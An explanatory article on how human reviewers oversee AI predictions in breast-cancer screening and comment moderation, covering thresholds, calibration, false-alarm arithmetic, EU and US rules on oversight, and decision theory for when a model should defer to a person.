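# Human review of AI predictions in healthcare and toxic-comment moderation: why the model is one step in the decision, and how well the combination works

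## From a model's score to a decision: two working examples

In human review of AI predictions, a machine-learning model makes a prediction about each incoming case, and a person examines some or all of the cases and can set or change the outcome. Hospitals use this arrangement to read medical images, and online platforms use it to decide which comments stay up. The prediction is one step in a decision workflow, which is the whole sequence from incoming case to final action. The alternative is standalone use, where the model's output settles a case without human review.

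The same model can be used in very different workflows. A person may review every case or one in ten, form a view before or after seeing the model's output, and step in before anything has happened or only after someone complains. Breast screening and abusive-comment moderation cover most of this range. An important difference between them is that moderators have no test comparable to a biopsy, which can show whether a radiologist was right.

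### One mammogram

Screening programmes offer mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, at regular intervals to women without symptoms. In the German programme, each visit yields four images, two of each breast, and two radiologists judge them independently. If either sees something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains after the conference, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or MRI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 12 sites. Out of every 1,000 women whose images the radiologists read without a model, about 109 had their images discussed at a conference, 38 were recalled, 10 received a recommendation for biopsy and 6 turned out to have breast cancer.

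This procedure is called double reading, and the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest it over single reading. It takes a lot of expert time, nearly all of it on healthy women.

At the same German sites, radiologists could open the images in a viewer that runs a model called Vara MG. The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious examinations, it works as a safety net. The radiologist first reads the images without the software's help. If she enters a normal result, the viewer shows an alert, marks the suspect region, and requires her to confirm or change her decision. The second reader, the conference and the recall stay as they were.

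A Swedish trial called MASAI gave its model a larger part, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Sorting cases by a model's score so that they receive different amounts of human attention is called triage. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to switch the marks on only at the end of a reading. The top 1% carried an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hard cases could still go to a consensus meeting, and only radiologists could recall a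 woman or give her a normal result.

Only 7.2% of the examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten women had one reader instead of two. As of July 2026, the European guidelines suggest adding AI support to double reading, but suggest against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. The Swedish design falls somewhere between these two recommendations. The European Commission rates the certainty of the evidence for both as very low.

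### One comment

Suppose a reader of a news site types "You are an idiot" under an article. The site's software sends the comment to a model that scores its toxicity, the degree to which human raters would judge it rude or abusive enough to drive people out of a discussion. For years the usual choice was Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but much of the research on comment moderation depends on it.

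Perspective gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives 0.8 as a plausible score for this comment. The next step depends on the site's threshold, the score at which the workflow starts to treat a case differently. A copy of the documentation in ModsysML's *Google*, a guide for users of another moderation tool, describes two set-ups. A platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. The insult would then appear immediately, though a threshold of 0.7 would hold it for review. A large publisher might have moderators read every comment and spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's prediction is uncertain. Some sites can also step in before a comment is posted, using a plugin for the forum software Discourse that prompts writers to reconsider a probably toxic post.

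A moderator reads each comment in the queue and either publishes or removes it. Unlike the model, she can take the surrounding conversation into account. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective scores each text in isolation, so the same words get the same score between friends as between strangers. Perspective also ignores everything after the first 501 characters. If the moderator removes a comment, its author can appeal, and European Union law requires all but the smallest platforms to offer this option.

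### Errors and thresholds

A model that flags cases can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a harmless case, such as a healthy breast or a friendly joke. A false negative is a cancer or an abusive comment that the model does not flag. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, expects its models to miss kinds of abuse absent from their training data and to flag innocent comments that resemble past abuse. Sensitivity is the share of real cancers or toxic comments that the model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag.

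Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara on 117,709 stored examinations from Norway. Cancer was diagnosed in 937 cases. Radiologists had found 737 of these at screening, and the other 200 were interval cancers, meaning they were diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. The counts below are for version 2.1 of the software.

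| Scores that raise a flag | Examinations flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,605 | 778 | 159 | 83.0% | 89.9% |
| 9 and 10 | 24,151 | 833 | 104 | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 to 10 | 37,226 | 860 | 77 | 91.8% | 68.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 catches 82 more cancers but also flags about 24,500 more examinations without cancer, or about 300 for each extra cancer. The Norwegian radiologists recalled 3,808 examinations, and even the strictest threshold flags more than three times as many. It is therefore reasonable to have a second radiologist read an examination that scores 10, but not to recall the woman on the score alone.

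The figures overstate the accuracy of both the radiologists and the model in one way, because a cancer that stayed hidden for more than two years counts as a healthy breast. In the screening literature, a "false positive" usually means a recall that ends without a cancer diagnosis, which is an error of the whole workflow, including the radiologists. A model's false flag becomes a false positive in this sense only if people act on it.

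### What a score of 0.8 means

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the comments it scores 0.8 are toxic.

Transpara's scores rank examinations by how suspicious they are and don't give the probability of cancer. The maker set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of all examinations, with 10 for the most suspicious tenth. Of the Norwegian examinations that scored 10, only 5.5% had a cancer that radiologists found at screening, so a radiologist who took a 10 to mean near-certain cancer would be badly misled.

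Perspective's scores are harder to interpret. Raters mark each training comment as toxic or not, and its label is the share who marked it toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6. According to the documentation, a score of 0.9 therefore means that nine people in ten would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real discussion. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a score of 0.9 was exactly right on that collection, with nine toxic comments for every harmless one. About 2.5% of the news-site comments used in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) were toxic, or 39 harmless comments for each toxic one. Among those comments, the same score would go with nine toxic comments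 for every 39 harmless ones, so a comment with that score would have about a 19% chance of being toxic. A site can still use the scores to rank comments, but it has to choose its threshold by testing on its own comments.

### Disagreement, ignorance and change

A toxicity score of 0.5 can have two different causes. One is data uncertainty, which arises when people disagree about the comment, so the model has no single right answer to learn. Some of that disagreement depends on who the raters are. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants, other factors being equal. More training data of the same kind does not remove this uncertainty.

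The other cause is model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data. New America, a think tank, gives the example of white supremacists who write "Google" or "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs. A model whose training data predate this habit has no examples of it to learn from, and here adding examples does help. Engineers can estimate this uncertainty by training several copies of a model and comparing their scores. If ten copies all give a comment 0.5, the raters probably disagreed about similar comments. If some give 0.1 and others 0.9, the training data were not enough to determine the score.

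A moderator who knows the slang can quickly resolve the second kind of case. In the first kind, her judgment is just one more rating, and a colleague might have decided differently, so the platform needs a clearer rule or several moderators per comment. Some code words are so ordinary that every copy of the model gives them a low score. The model is then wrong without being uncertain, so no measure of its uncertainty will flag the comment for human review.

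Gaps like this become more common under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Kivlichan and colleagues trained models on discussions among Wikipedia editors from 2004 to 2015 and tested them on comments from about 50 news sites from 2015 to 2017. Their simplest model scored a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time on Wikipedia, but only 78% of the time on the news sites. Yet accuracy, the share of correct answers, rose from 92% to 96% because toxic comments were much rarer on the news sites. A program that approved every comment there would have been 97.5% accurate. Accuracy is a poor guide when the cases to be found are rare, as they are in both healthcare and comment moderation.

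A carefully chosen threshold may later pick out quite different cases if the patients, equipment or software change. Transpara 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of examinations in the Swedish trial and to 10.1% in Norway, where the women's ages and the X-ray machines were different. A software update can have a similar effect even when the patients are the same. Larsen and colleagues found that the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% with version 1.7 to 93.5% with version 2.1, although 11 cancers dropped out of the top score. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and when researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version, the number above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%.

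### Where a person can stand

In the German viewer, a radiologist reads every case with the model's advice. The model never decides a case, but it can influence where she looks and for how long. Under the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations in *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), she may overrule a finding without explaining why in her report. This right does not protect against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

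A person can instead read the same examination as the model without seeing its output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any examination above a set score went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed it. A high score can therefore send an examination to discussion, but the model cannot recall or clear anybody. The model doesn't influence the two first readings, which take as long as before.

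The news site with a threshold of 0.9 brings its moderators in later, and they read only the comments the model passes on. Handing a case to a person instead of deciding it is called deferral. Below the threshold, the model is in effect used standalone, and an insult that scores 0.8 stays up unless a reader reports it. The threshold therefore determines how much the model decides alone, as well as the balance between two kinds of error.

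People can also let the model make the first decision on every case and check afterwards, through appeals or audits. Appeals reveal only the errors that somebody notices and cares enough to contest. Someone whose comment was wrongly removed may appeal, but a woman wrongly told that her screening result is normal has no reason to. An audit, in which people re-examine a sample of settled cases, can find both kinds of error, though too late for anyone already harmed. Screening programmes use registers of interval cancers as a slow form of audit.

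Many workflows mix these positions. The Swedish trial, for instance, combined advice with triage, and its results do not apply to designs where radiologists never see the score. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, pooled three prospective studies that used the model in different positions, but advised against using the pooled figure because the studies addressed different questions.

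### What each kind of evidence can answer

Legal texts establish what an organisation must offer, such as a person to appeal to, but not whether offering it improves decisions. We can use decision theory to work out which cases a model should pass to a human reviewer, once somebody has decided how bad each kind of error is and how much a reviewer's time is worth.

Simulations replay stored cases to estimate what a workflow would have achieved, so they must assume how the people in it would have acted. Kivlichan and colleagues assume that the moderator labels every comment correctly. Eisemann and colleagues describe a further problem with stored scans. If only the model finds an old scan suspicious, nobody sent the woman for tests at the time, so her true condition remains uncertain. Laboratory experiments instead measure what real people do with a prediction, usually with less at stake than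 in a clinic.

Randomised trials can show whether a workflow changes what happens to patients. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared the interval cancers in the two groups. Observational studies of routine use cover more places and more ordinary conditions, but their groups may differ from the outset. The German radiologists chose when to open the AI viewer. The model rated 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal and 53% of the others, so Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust for that difference before comparing the groups.

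## Reasons and rules for keeping people in the decision

There are four reasons for people to review a model's predictions: most alarms about rare events are false, people often know things the model does not, some cases have no single right answer, and someone has to be accountable for the outcome. Better models weaken the first two reasons much more than the last two. European and American lawmakers have written some of these reasons into rules, but few of the rules require a person to review every case.

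### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 comments and 2.5% of them are toxic, as on the news sites Kivlichan and colleagues used. Its model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 90% of the toxic comments and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22,500 | 48,750 | 71,250 |
| Not flagged | 2,500 | 926,250 | 928,750 |
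| Total | 25,000 | 975,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 32% of the flagged comments are toxic. There are 39 harmless comments for every toxic one, so even the model's small error rate on harmless comments produces more false flags than there are toxic comments on the whole site. If π is the share of toxic comments, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)). Breast cancer is rarer than toxic comments, and at the German rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in only about 10% of its flags.

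A platform that removed every flagged comment would therefore take down more than two harmless comments for each toxic one. Suppose instead that a moderator reads the flagged comments, and that she is as accurate as the model but makes her mistakes independently of it. She confirms 20,250 of the toxic comments and wrongly confirms about 2,440 of the harmless ones, so 89% of the removals are correct. Her check achieves much more than the model's because 32% of the comments she reads are toxic, compared with 2.5% of those the model screens. But she lets through 2,250 toxic comments that the model caught, and she never sees the 2,500 that it missed.

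This arithmetic doesn't depend on the second check being human. A second model would be cheaper, and a better first model might make the check unnecessary. If the first model had the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.75%, about 90% of its flags would be correct without any review.

But a second check helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, and two models with similar training data tend to do so. If both have learned to treat a certain word as abuse, both will flag a friend who uses it as a joke. If the second model repeats every mistake of the first, the share of correct flags stays at 32%. A person is more likely to make mistakes on different comments, unless she sees the model's score first and follows it. So false alarms are a good reason for human review while models produce many of them and other models can't catch them, but a weaker one as specificity rises.

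### Information outside the model's reach

A person can avoid some of the model's mistakes by using information that the model doesn't have. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, describes clinicians who weigh a program's recommendation along with other information they have. A radiologist may know that a patient has felt a lump, or that a suspicious distortion in the image is a scar from earlier surgery. A moderator may see that "You are an idiot" is a reply to a friend's story about locking himself out of his car. Training can't enable a model to find these facts if its input doesn't contain them.

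The obvious response to missing context is to give the model more information, since each added fact removes one reason to ask a person. The FDA gives the example of software that combines family history, earlier mammogram results and a genetic test result, then suggests that a clinician consider more frequent screening. A developer can likewise give a moderation model the whole thread instead of one comment.

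People may also use their extra information badly. Ben Green reviewed the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and when to override it. If the decision is yes or no and both kinds of error matter equally, overrides improve the results only if more than half of them are correct. When a model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer therefore has to find cases where its error rate is above 50%, more than ten times its average of 5%.

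Some information is strong enough to pass that test. A surgical scar can fully explain a distortion, and no score should then outweigh it. A vague impression that the patient seems worried probably isn't strong enough. We can't infer how much context helps just from the fact that people know more. Researchers have tested this by giving some radiologists the patient's history and withholding it from others.

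As models take in whole medical records and conversations, this argument for review narrows to facts that nobody has recorded. Some will remain, because a patient may mention a symptom only when a doctor asks about it, and a user whose comment was removed may explain a private joke only on appeal. But software can ask questions too, so the argument also depends on what people are willing to tell a machine.

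### Cases without a single right answer

When people disagree despite having all the information, more of it does not help. For *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, researchers asked 17,280 people to rate comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. The gap between LGBTQ+ participants and others was one of several. Young adults were more likely than older people to call a comment toxic, and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to do so than those who had not.

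If 60% of raters find a comment toxic, a model's "toxic" label will conflict with the judgment of the other 40%, however good the model becomes. Human moderators would also disagree about this comment. If each moderator judges as a randomly chosen rater would, two moderators will agree on it only 52% of the time, and a panel of five that decides by majority would remove it 68% of the time. A model would at least label the same text the same way each time.

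The researchers also tuned a toxicity model to individual raters, which improved its accuracy by 86% on average. A platform could therefore let each reader set a personal filter, so that no moderator would have to decide what counts as toxic for everyone.

Personal filters make sense for choosing what each reader sees, but whether a comment should stay on the site at all is one decision for everyone. A very good model might predict that 60% of all readers, and 80% of the group the comment mocks, would find it toxic. Somebody still has to decide which percentage should count, and users can reasonably argue about the choice. Similarly, in medicine, a biopsy can show whether a growth is cancer, but no test can determine how many healthy women a screening programme should recall to find one more cancer.

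Disagreement is a lasting reason to keep people in charge of the rules and thresholds and to have them review cases the rules did not foresee, but it is a much weaker reason to have a single moderator read every disputed comment.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

One argument for keeping a person in each decision is that someone can always be held responsible for it. A woman whose cancer was missed by a screening programme wants someone to explain what happened and, if the mistake was avoidable, to bear the consequences. The author of a deleted comment wants someone who can restore it. Software can generate an explanation, but it can't lose a medical licence or pay compensation.

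But this person may have had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one important tank. The operators relied on misleading readings, concluded that too much water was flowing, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that "except for human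 failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people.

A radiologist might dismiss a software alert about a spot that turns out to be cancer. To a court or the patient, it would look as if she had ignored a correct warning. The many false alerts she correctly dismissed that month would be much less visible.

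Elish's examples are a warning against placing all the responsibility on whoever is nearest. A better arrangement would match responsibility to control. The hospital chose the model, set the threshold and decided how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, so it should answer for those choices. A person who hears an appeal is also in a better position than an operator facing an emergency, because she can take her time, hear from the person affected and reverse the decision.

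This reason for human involvement applies even when a model is accurate. If the model wrongly clears one woman in 100,000, that woman still has a legitimate complaint. But the argument does not require a doctor to check every result. A hospital can answer for unchecked results, as it already does for many automated laboratory tests, provided that someone there can investigate complaints and change the workflow. Some healthcare systems have begun to remove human review in stages.

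### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system.

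A hospital could meet all of these requirements without having a doctor examine every case, because oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only in remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

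As of December 2026, Article 14 is not yet binding. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Breast-screening software would normally fall under the later date. Comment moderation is not among the uses in Annex III, so Article 14 will not apply to it on either date.

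For hospitals, the duty may turn out narrower than it is in the current text. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may limit several of the Act's requirements there, including Article 14. The European Union has also clarified a grace period for older systems. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly, so a screening programme could be using such software for years.

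Legal scholars doubt that Article 14 will do much about automation bias even when it applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on the supplier and so doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't control the length of a radiologist's shift. Enforcement is also difficult. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer has recognised automation bias. It is much harder for an inspector to check that a tired employee would press a stop button at the right moment than to check that the system has one.

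### When a score already counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is already in force and comes closer to a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

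Because the rule includes the word "solely", an organization could easily get around it by employing someone to approve whatever the computer proposes. Green quotes the British data protection regulator, which does not accept such rubber-stamping as real human involvement.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another way around it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA maintained that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, in the wording that the law firm Michalsons reproduces. Otherwise an applicant could fall into a gap between the two companies, because the lender usually cannot explain how the agency calculated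 the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which means that it applies even if nobody objects, as another law firm explains in Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

The ruling concerned credit scores that one company passed to another, so applying it to a hospital or a platform is an inference. In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read every examination and the score affected how many colleagues also read it, so the decision would be hard to describe as automated. If a programme instead sent out normal results for low scores without a reader, Article 22 would probably apply. On a platform, removing an insult might be too minor to count as a significant effect, but closing an account that somebody depends on for income might well qualify.

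When a person reviews every case and almost always agrees with the model, it is hard to tell whether the review is meaningful, because careful review can also produce high agreement. Most women screened for breast cancer are healthy, for example, so a careful radiologist and a good model will agree on the great majority of them. To find out whether the radiologist is rubber-stamping the model's predictions, a regulator would have to look at the cases the model got wrong and see how often she corrected it.

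A European Commission proposal, separate from the AI Act amendments, would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped the change from a draft compromise text.

### Complaints about removed comments

For comment moderation, the most relevant European rule is Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which applies after a removal. It requires platforms to handle complaints, reverse unjustified decisions without undue delay, and give the complainant a reasoned answer that mentions out-of-court dispute settlement. Under paragraph 6, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not leave the decisions entirely to software.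 The paragraph does not require a person to see a comment before the platform removes it.

The requirement that staff supervise complaint decisions may not mean that a person has to read each complaint. According to a 2024 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, "supervision" could also mean that software proposes an answer to every complaint while qualified staff set its instructions and inspect a sample. The more natural reading is that a human moderator looks at each complaint, but that could require enormous labour. The difference matters a great deal to the person complaining. If a model removed their comment because it misclassified a joke, a similar model may well make the same mistake on appeal.

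Appeals matter more now that automated removal has become normal. Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued that platforms should use automated moderation only temporarily, and should make it transparent and easy to appeal. Six years later, York and McSherry (2026) returned to the subject for the same group in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

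### Software that a doctor can check

American law uses human review in a different way, as a condition for lighter regulation. Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which brings it under FDA oversight. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The FDA explained its current interpretation of the exemption on January 29, 2026, in guidance that is not legally binding. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

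- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, for example diagnoses, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgment with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

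Mammography software fails the criterion on images, so it remains a device even if radiologists carefully check its output. Its manufacturer therefore has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, but device status does not by itself rule out standalone use.

The criterion on independent review is the part of the guidance that comes closest to explaining how people should oversee the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also warn the doctor about missing or unusual patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review the recommendation. The FDA adds that time pressure increases automation bias, which can lead doctors to follow bad advice or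 fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, even though the program gives only one answer. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it stays under FDA oversight. Software that gives its recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device, because no professional checks the recommendations first.

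The FDA's commissioner presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lawyers at the firm Covington describe useful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation. The guidance still rests on the questionable assumption that a doctor who knows how developers tested a complex model can judge its individual predictions. She can use that knowledge to judge whether the model suits patients like hers, but she has to decide whether it is right about this patient, and she may still be unable to tell.

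### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that if people cannot do the overseeing, rules of this kind can do harm by making it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency that wants to use a controversial risk score can reassure its critics by pointing to the official who has the last word, instead of defending the score itself. If the score later causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official, much as Elish describes.

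Green extends the point to online platforms, saying in Hindi that their reviewers are often on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review" (*Green*, 2025). At 30 seconds each, the 71,250 flagged comments in the earlier example would take almost 600 hours to read. A platform that cuts its staff has to review fewer comments or spend less time on each.

His conclusion probably applies less to breast screening than to the government decisions he studied. Biopsies and interval cancers reveal many of a screening programme's mistakes, whereas a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that person would have done if released. The programme can measure how often radiologists correct the model, and can redesign the workflow if they rarely do.

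Whether the rule helps also depends on what would happen without it. If an agency would use the algorithm anyway, even a weak human check may prevent some harm. If the promise of human oversight is what makes the algorithm politically acceptable, dropping the promise might keep a bad system out of use. Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that decision and show that the proposed form of oversight works, with data on how well people perform in that role. Stating that a human makes the final decision would no longer be enough. The public would then review and approve the plan.

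## Theory: which cases a model should hand over

A model should defer a case when the harm that human review would prevent, on average, outweighs the burden of the review. The oldest version of the theory assumes that the reviewer is always right, so the decision depends only on the model's uncertainty, the harm of an error and the burden of a review. Later versions also consider which cases the reviewer is good at, and some train the model to complement her.

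### Removing, leaving or asking

Suppose a site's model gives each comment a well-calibrated probability p of being abusive. The site can remove the comment, leave it up or ask a moderator. It assigns a penalty of 1 to removing a harmless comment, 20 to leaving an abusive one up and 0.2 to asking a moderator, so five reviews count as much as one wrong removal.

Removal is a mistake only if the comment is harmless, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Leaving the comment up is a mistake only if it is abusive, so the expected cost is 20p. If the moderator is always right, asking costs 0.2 whatever p is. The cheapest choice is therefore to:

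- remove the comment if 1 − p is below 0.2, which means that p is above 0.8;
- leave it up if 20p is below 0.2, which means that p is below 0.01;
- ask the moderator if p is anywhere in between.

If a false positive costs F, a false negative costs N and a review costs r, the upper threshold is 1 − r/F and the lower one is r/N. Engineers call handing over a case the reject option, because the system "rejects" the case instead of classifying it. The threshold rule is called Chow's rule, after Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

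The textbook form of the rule treats both errors as equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses an example in which a review counts as 0.2 of an error. The model then decides alone only if p is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so the band of cases it hands over is centred on 0.5. If a false negative becomes 20 times as bad and nothing else changes, the upper end of the band stays at 0.8 but the lower end falls to 0.01, which moves the centre to about 0.4.

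The comments most worth reviewing are much further from 0.5 than that, at a p of about 0.048, which means the model rates them as about 95% likely to be harmless. Without a moderator, this is where the site would switch from leaving comments up to removing them, because 20p equals 1 − p. Either choice has an expected loss of about 0.95 there, so a review saves 0.75. At a p of 0.5, the site could remove the comment at an expected loss of 0.5, so a review saves only 0.3.

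### Reviewers who make mistakes

Doctors face a similar choice when they consider ordering a test, which corresponds to sending a comment to a moderator. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. Both thresholds depend on how reliable the test is.

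If she has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, she misses a tenth of the abusive comments and wrongly removes a twentieth of the harmless ones. The expected loss from asking her is then 0.2 + 20p × 0.1 + (1 − p) × 0.05, or 0.25 + 1.95p. Comparing this with 1 − p and 20p gives the second row of the table, and the other rows follow the same way.

| Moderator's sensitivity | Moderator's specificity | Leave up if p is below | Remove if p is above |
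|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.041 | 0.057 |

If the moderator is only fairly good, the upper threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.25. When p is 0.5, removing the comment has an expected loss of 0.5, while asking her has an expected loss of about 1.2, because she will sometimes clear an abusive comment that the site would otherwise have removed. Even if her time counted for nothing, asking her would be worse than removing the comment for any p above 0.32.

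The table probably exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that the moderator's error rates are the same for every comment. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the same assumption leads doctors to test too little. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cut-off for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Similarly, a moderator who knows that a comment is probably abusive can choose to clear it only when she is sure, though knowing the model's score may also bias her. The assumption causes an error in the other direction if the comments that are hard for the model are also hard for her.

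### A price for review, or a limit on it

Most sites know how many moderators they have, but few could say how many reviews they would do to prevent one wrong removal. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that knowing the number of moderators is enough to choose which cases to hand over. The paper compares three goals: minimising total loss when each review adds a set amount, automating as many cases as possible within a target error rate, and making as few errors as possible while automating a fixed share. All three lead to the same kind of rule, which is to calculate the expected loss of the model's best decision on each case and hand over the cases where it is highest.

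A site with a review capacity of α can therefore rank its comments by the smaller of 1 − p and 20p, and have moderators read the top α. Suppose the moderators have time to read two of four comments, whose values of p are 0.02, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9. The review scores are 0.40, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10, so they should read the second and third. Many simulations instead use the score p(1 − p), which ranks comments by how close p is to 0.5. That score would pick the third and fourth, although reviewing the fourth can save at most 0.10.

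The thresholds also require accurate probabilities, which real models rarely produce. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against using Chow's rule when the probabilities are only estimates. The lower threshold is especially sensitive to small errors. If a comment's true p is 0.02 but the model gives 0.005, the site leaves the comment up at an expected cost of 0.4, when human review would have had a cost of 0.2. Perspective's scores and Transpara's scale from 1 to 10 cannot go into the formula without further calibration.

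One remedy is to try pairs of thresholds on labelled cases and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reports that thresholds found this way do better than Chow's rule on real data. Another remedy is to train two classifiers, since the decision depends only on which side of each threshold p falls. Charoenphakdee and colleagues train one to detect whether p is above the lower threshold and the other to detect whether it is above the upper one. If the two disagree, the case goes to a person. A site with a fixed review capacity only has to put the cases in the right order.

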